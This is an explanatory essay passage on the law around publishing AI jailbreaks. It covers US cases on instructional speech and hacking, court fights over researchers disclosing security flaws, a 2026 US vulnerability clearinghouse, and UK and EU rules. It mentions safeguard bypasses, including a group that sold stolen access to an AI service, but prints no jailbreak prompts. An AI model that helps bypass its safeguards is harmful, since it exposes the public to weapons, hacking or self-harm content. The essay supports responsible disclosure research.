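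A court may treat detailed instructions differently from advocacy. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* concerned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man who had used it murdered three people in 1993, and their relatives sued the publisher. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead. It held that the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who deliberately helps a murderer, even if the help is in a book. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. The court suggested that only foreseeing misuse would often not be enough to make a publisher liable. The publisher settled in 1999, before a jury could decide the case.

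Intent also matters under a 1999 federal law on teaching people to make bombs and weapons of mass destruction. Such teaching is a crime if the teacher intends it to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the particular person being taught intends to commit one. A video maker with a million anonymous viewers will seldom know that about any of them. The law can therefore punish someone who helps one known criminal more harshly than someone who helps several unknown ones through a public video.

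It is unclear whether courts would treat a jailbreak prompt as speech or as a tool. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that code was speech but let the government regulate what it did when run. A prompt is often plain English, which supports treating it as speech, but it also makes a machine do something as soon as somebody pastes it in.

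Showing a jailbroken model's output can be illegal even if the prompt is hidden. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made by AI. A presenter who shows such an image to prove that a jailbreak works could commit the offence.

### Hacking law, copyright and terms of use

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids using a computer without authorisation. People who jailbreak a chatbot from their own account are allowed to use it, though not in that way. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. That reasoning probably protects most people who jailbreak chatbots, but it wouldn't protect anyone who got in with a stolen password.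 In December 2024 Microsoft used the act to sue a group that had broken into its AI service with customers' stolen credentials, got around the safeguards and sold access to others.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must test in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make products or their users safer. Someone who posts a working prompt for getting weapons instructions from a model would find it hard to qualify. It is also uncertain whether getting a forbidden answer counts as finding a security flaw. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and companies can still sue.

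US copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Some researchers feared that an AI company might call its safeguards such a lock, so they asked for an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office thought the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' terms of use and account bans, which an exemption couldn't change. The refusal left researchers without the clear protection they wanted, though it didn't make jailbreaking illegal.

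Breaking a company's terms of use isn't normally a crime. The company can close the account or sue for breach of contract, but to win substantial damages it would usually have to prove a loss. That could be difficult if a truthful video mainly caused embarrassment. When Proven Industries complained about lost customers, the judge was largely unreceptive. A company's safe harbour can remove the risk of a lawsuit over testing, but it may not cover publication.

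### Three attempts to stop publication

Courts have barely considered jailbreak videos, but companies and a transit agency have asked judges to stop researchers from publishing other security flaws. Only the researchers who gave the longest notice had to wait years to publish.

| | Boston transit card | Mifare chip | Volkswagen immobiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before planned publication | About ten days | About seven months | About nine months, to the chip's maker |
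| Court's decision | Ten-day order, then no injunction | No injunction | Temporary injunction until trial |
| What happened to the research | The agency's own court filings revealed much of it | Published in October 2008 | Published in August 2015, with one sentence removed |

In August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned a talk on Boston's fare cards at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. They had found that anyone with a cheap card writer could put up to $655.36 on a paper ticket. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) sued them less than 48 hours before the talk. That Saturday, a duty judge barred them from sharing information that would help someone attack the fare system. He thought the talk would count as "transmission" of a program under the hacking law, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay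 Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014).

Ten days later a different judge lifted the order and refused the MBTA's request for another five months of silence. He thought the law probably covered sending code to a computer, not describing a flaw to an audience. He also doubted that the MBTA had shown the $5,000 loss the law required. He didn't need to decide the MBTA's argument, citing *Brandenburg*, that the talk would encourage crime and so wasn't protected speech. The case therefore helps people who give talks, but it is less clear how a court would treat a finished prompt that viewers could send straight to a model.

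The lawsuit also revealed what the MBTA wanted to hide. The agency attached the students' slides and confidential report to its public court filings, which contained enough detail for others to repeat the attack on the paper tickets, according to The Tech's *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* (2008). The students' lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) said the talk would have left out key details, though its advertised description promised to release software tools. The MBTA dropped its claims against the students in October, and by December the two sides had agreed to work together on improvements.

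Boston's plastic cards and London's Oyster card both used the Mifare Classic chip. In July 2008 the chip's maker, NXP, had asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud University from publishing an article about its weaknesses. NXP said it needed time for extra security measures and wanted to prevent large-scale cloning of the chip, according to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008).

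The court refused. According to *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), it considered scientific publication very important in a democratic society and would allow limits on free speech only for an "urgent and obvious threat to society". Silicon Semiconductor quoted the court as blaming NXP's losses on "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings" rather than on the article.

The English High Court reached the opposite conclusion in June 2013. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues had found weaknesses in a chip that Volkswagen and other carmakers used in their immobilisers. Their paper included the chip's secret algorithm, as York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains. The researchers had worked it out from software sold online, and the judge thought the software's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly. He accepted the value of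 academic free speech but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars.

Volkswagen would have accepted a paper without the algorithm, but the researchers wanted to publish the full paper. The university said it was disappointed by the high court's decision but respected it, and postponed publication, according to *Volkswagen wins high court block on luxury car hack codes* (2013).

Both European courts had to weigh free expression against harm, so their different rulings probably stem largely from the facts. Radboud's researchers had studied the chip themselves, while Garcia's team relied on information that may have leaked. A person who finds a jailbreak by typing into a chatbot is closer to Radboud's position, while someone who gets one from a friend in a confidential bounty programme is closer to Garcia's. A universal weapons jailbreak would also be far easier to present as an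 urgent threat to society than a way to clone transit cards.

### The US clearinghouse

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse, which companies can join voluntarily, is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and help distribute patches. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which could apply to a viewer who used a jailbreak for hacking. It doesn't mention jailbreaks or the people who publish them.

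The government launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. It mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced a tool that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Suitable reports then become cases in VINCE, an existing system for coordinated disclosure (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

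This is very different from the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, since it wasn't designed to grade jailbreaks and doesn't pay researchers. According to the law firm Steptoe, people can report flaws to VINCE anonymously, and the flaws and suggested fixes are later published there. Publishing a weapons jailbreak this way would be dangerous if the public version included the prompt. But CERT/CC, which CISA sponsors, left the prompts out of its April 2025 notice about two jailbreaks, and Gold Eagle could do the same.

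CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) does not cover AI safety topics, including risks to human life and health. A researcher with a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm would probably still have to approach the company directly.

Companies may also worry that sharing reports exposes them to lawsuits. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, recommends that they check whether a 2015 law protects them when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Even if the law covered a report of a jailbreak involving cyberattacks, it might not cover a report of a jailbreak involving biology.

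### British and European rules

British law is stricter than American law in some ways. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, supplying a program or data can be a crime if the supplier believes somebody is likely to use it for hacking, even if the supplier doesn't want them to. A prompt that unlocks help with cyberattacks might count, though this is largely untested. The Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it a crime to record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Journalism and academic research can be reasonable excuses. A YouTuber who saved a full bomb recipe to prove that a jailbreak worked would need a court to treat the video as journalism or research.

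The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents, but those duties don't apply to an outsider who publishes a jailbreak. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post and to let the user appeal, which should help video creators who get a mistaken strike, as Null Byte did.

In July 2026, the British and Dutch cybersecurity centres also joined US and Japanese agencies in issuing CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It encourages suppliers to publish disclosure policies and cooperate with researchers, but it is guidance that an AI company can ignore.

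### Lawful but unwise

The Boston students won in court, but security experts disagreed about whether they had behaved well. One analyst quoted in *MBTA Loses Gag Order Battle Against MIT Security Researchers* (Prince, 2008) called the planned talk "plain and simple" irresponsible disclosure. Another, Chenxi Wang, thought the students had been right to notify the MBTA and that the agency would do better to work with them. Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, told The Tech that he would have given the agency more time, though he thought public disclosure was a good thing.

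At worst, that talk would probably have let some people ride the subway free. An American who posts a universal jailbreak the day they find it, without warning the company, may also be acting lawfully, provided they don't intend to help a criminal. The jailbreak could do much more harm, and the law offers very little protection against that until somebody misuses the prompt.

The wiser choice sometimes carries more legal risk. Warning a second company about a shared weakness may breach a non-disclosure agreement. Someone in Britain who keeps a model's full answer about explosives to show the model's developer may have to justify having it. Researchers can make this easier by stopping the model as soon as the failure is clear and reporting only as much of the answer as the company needs.
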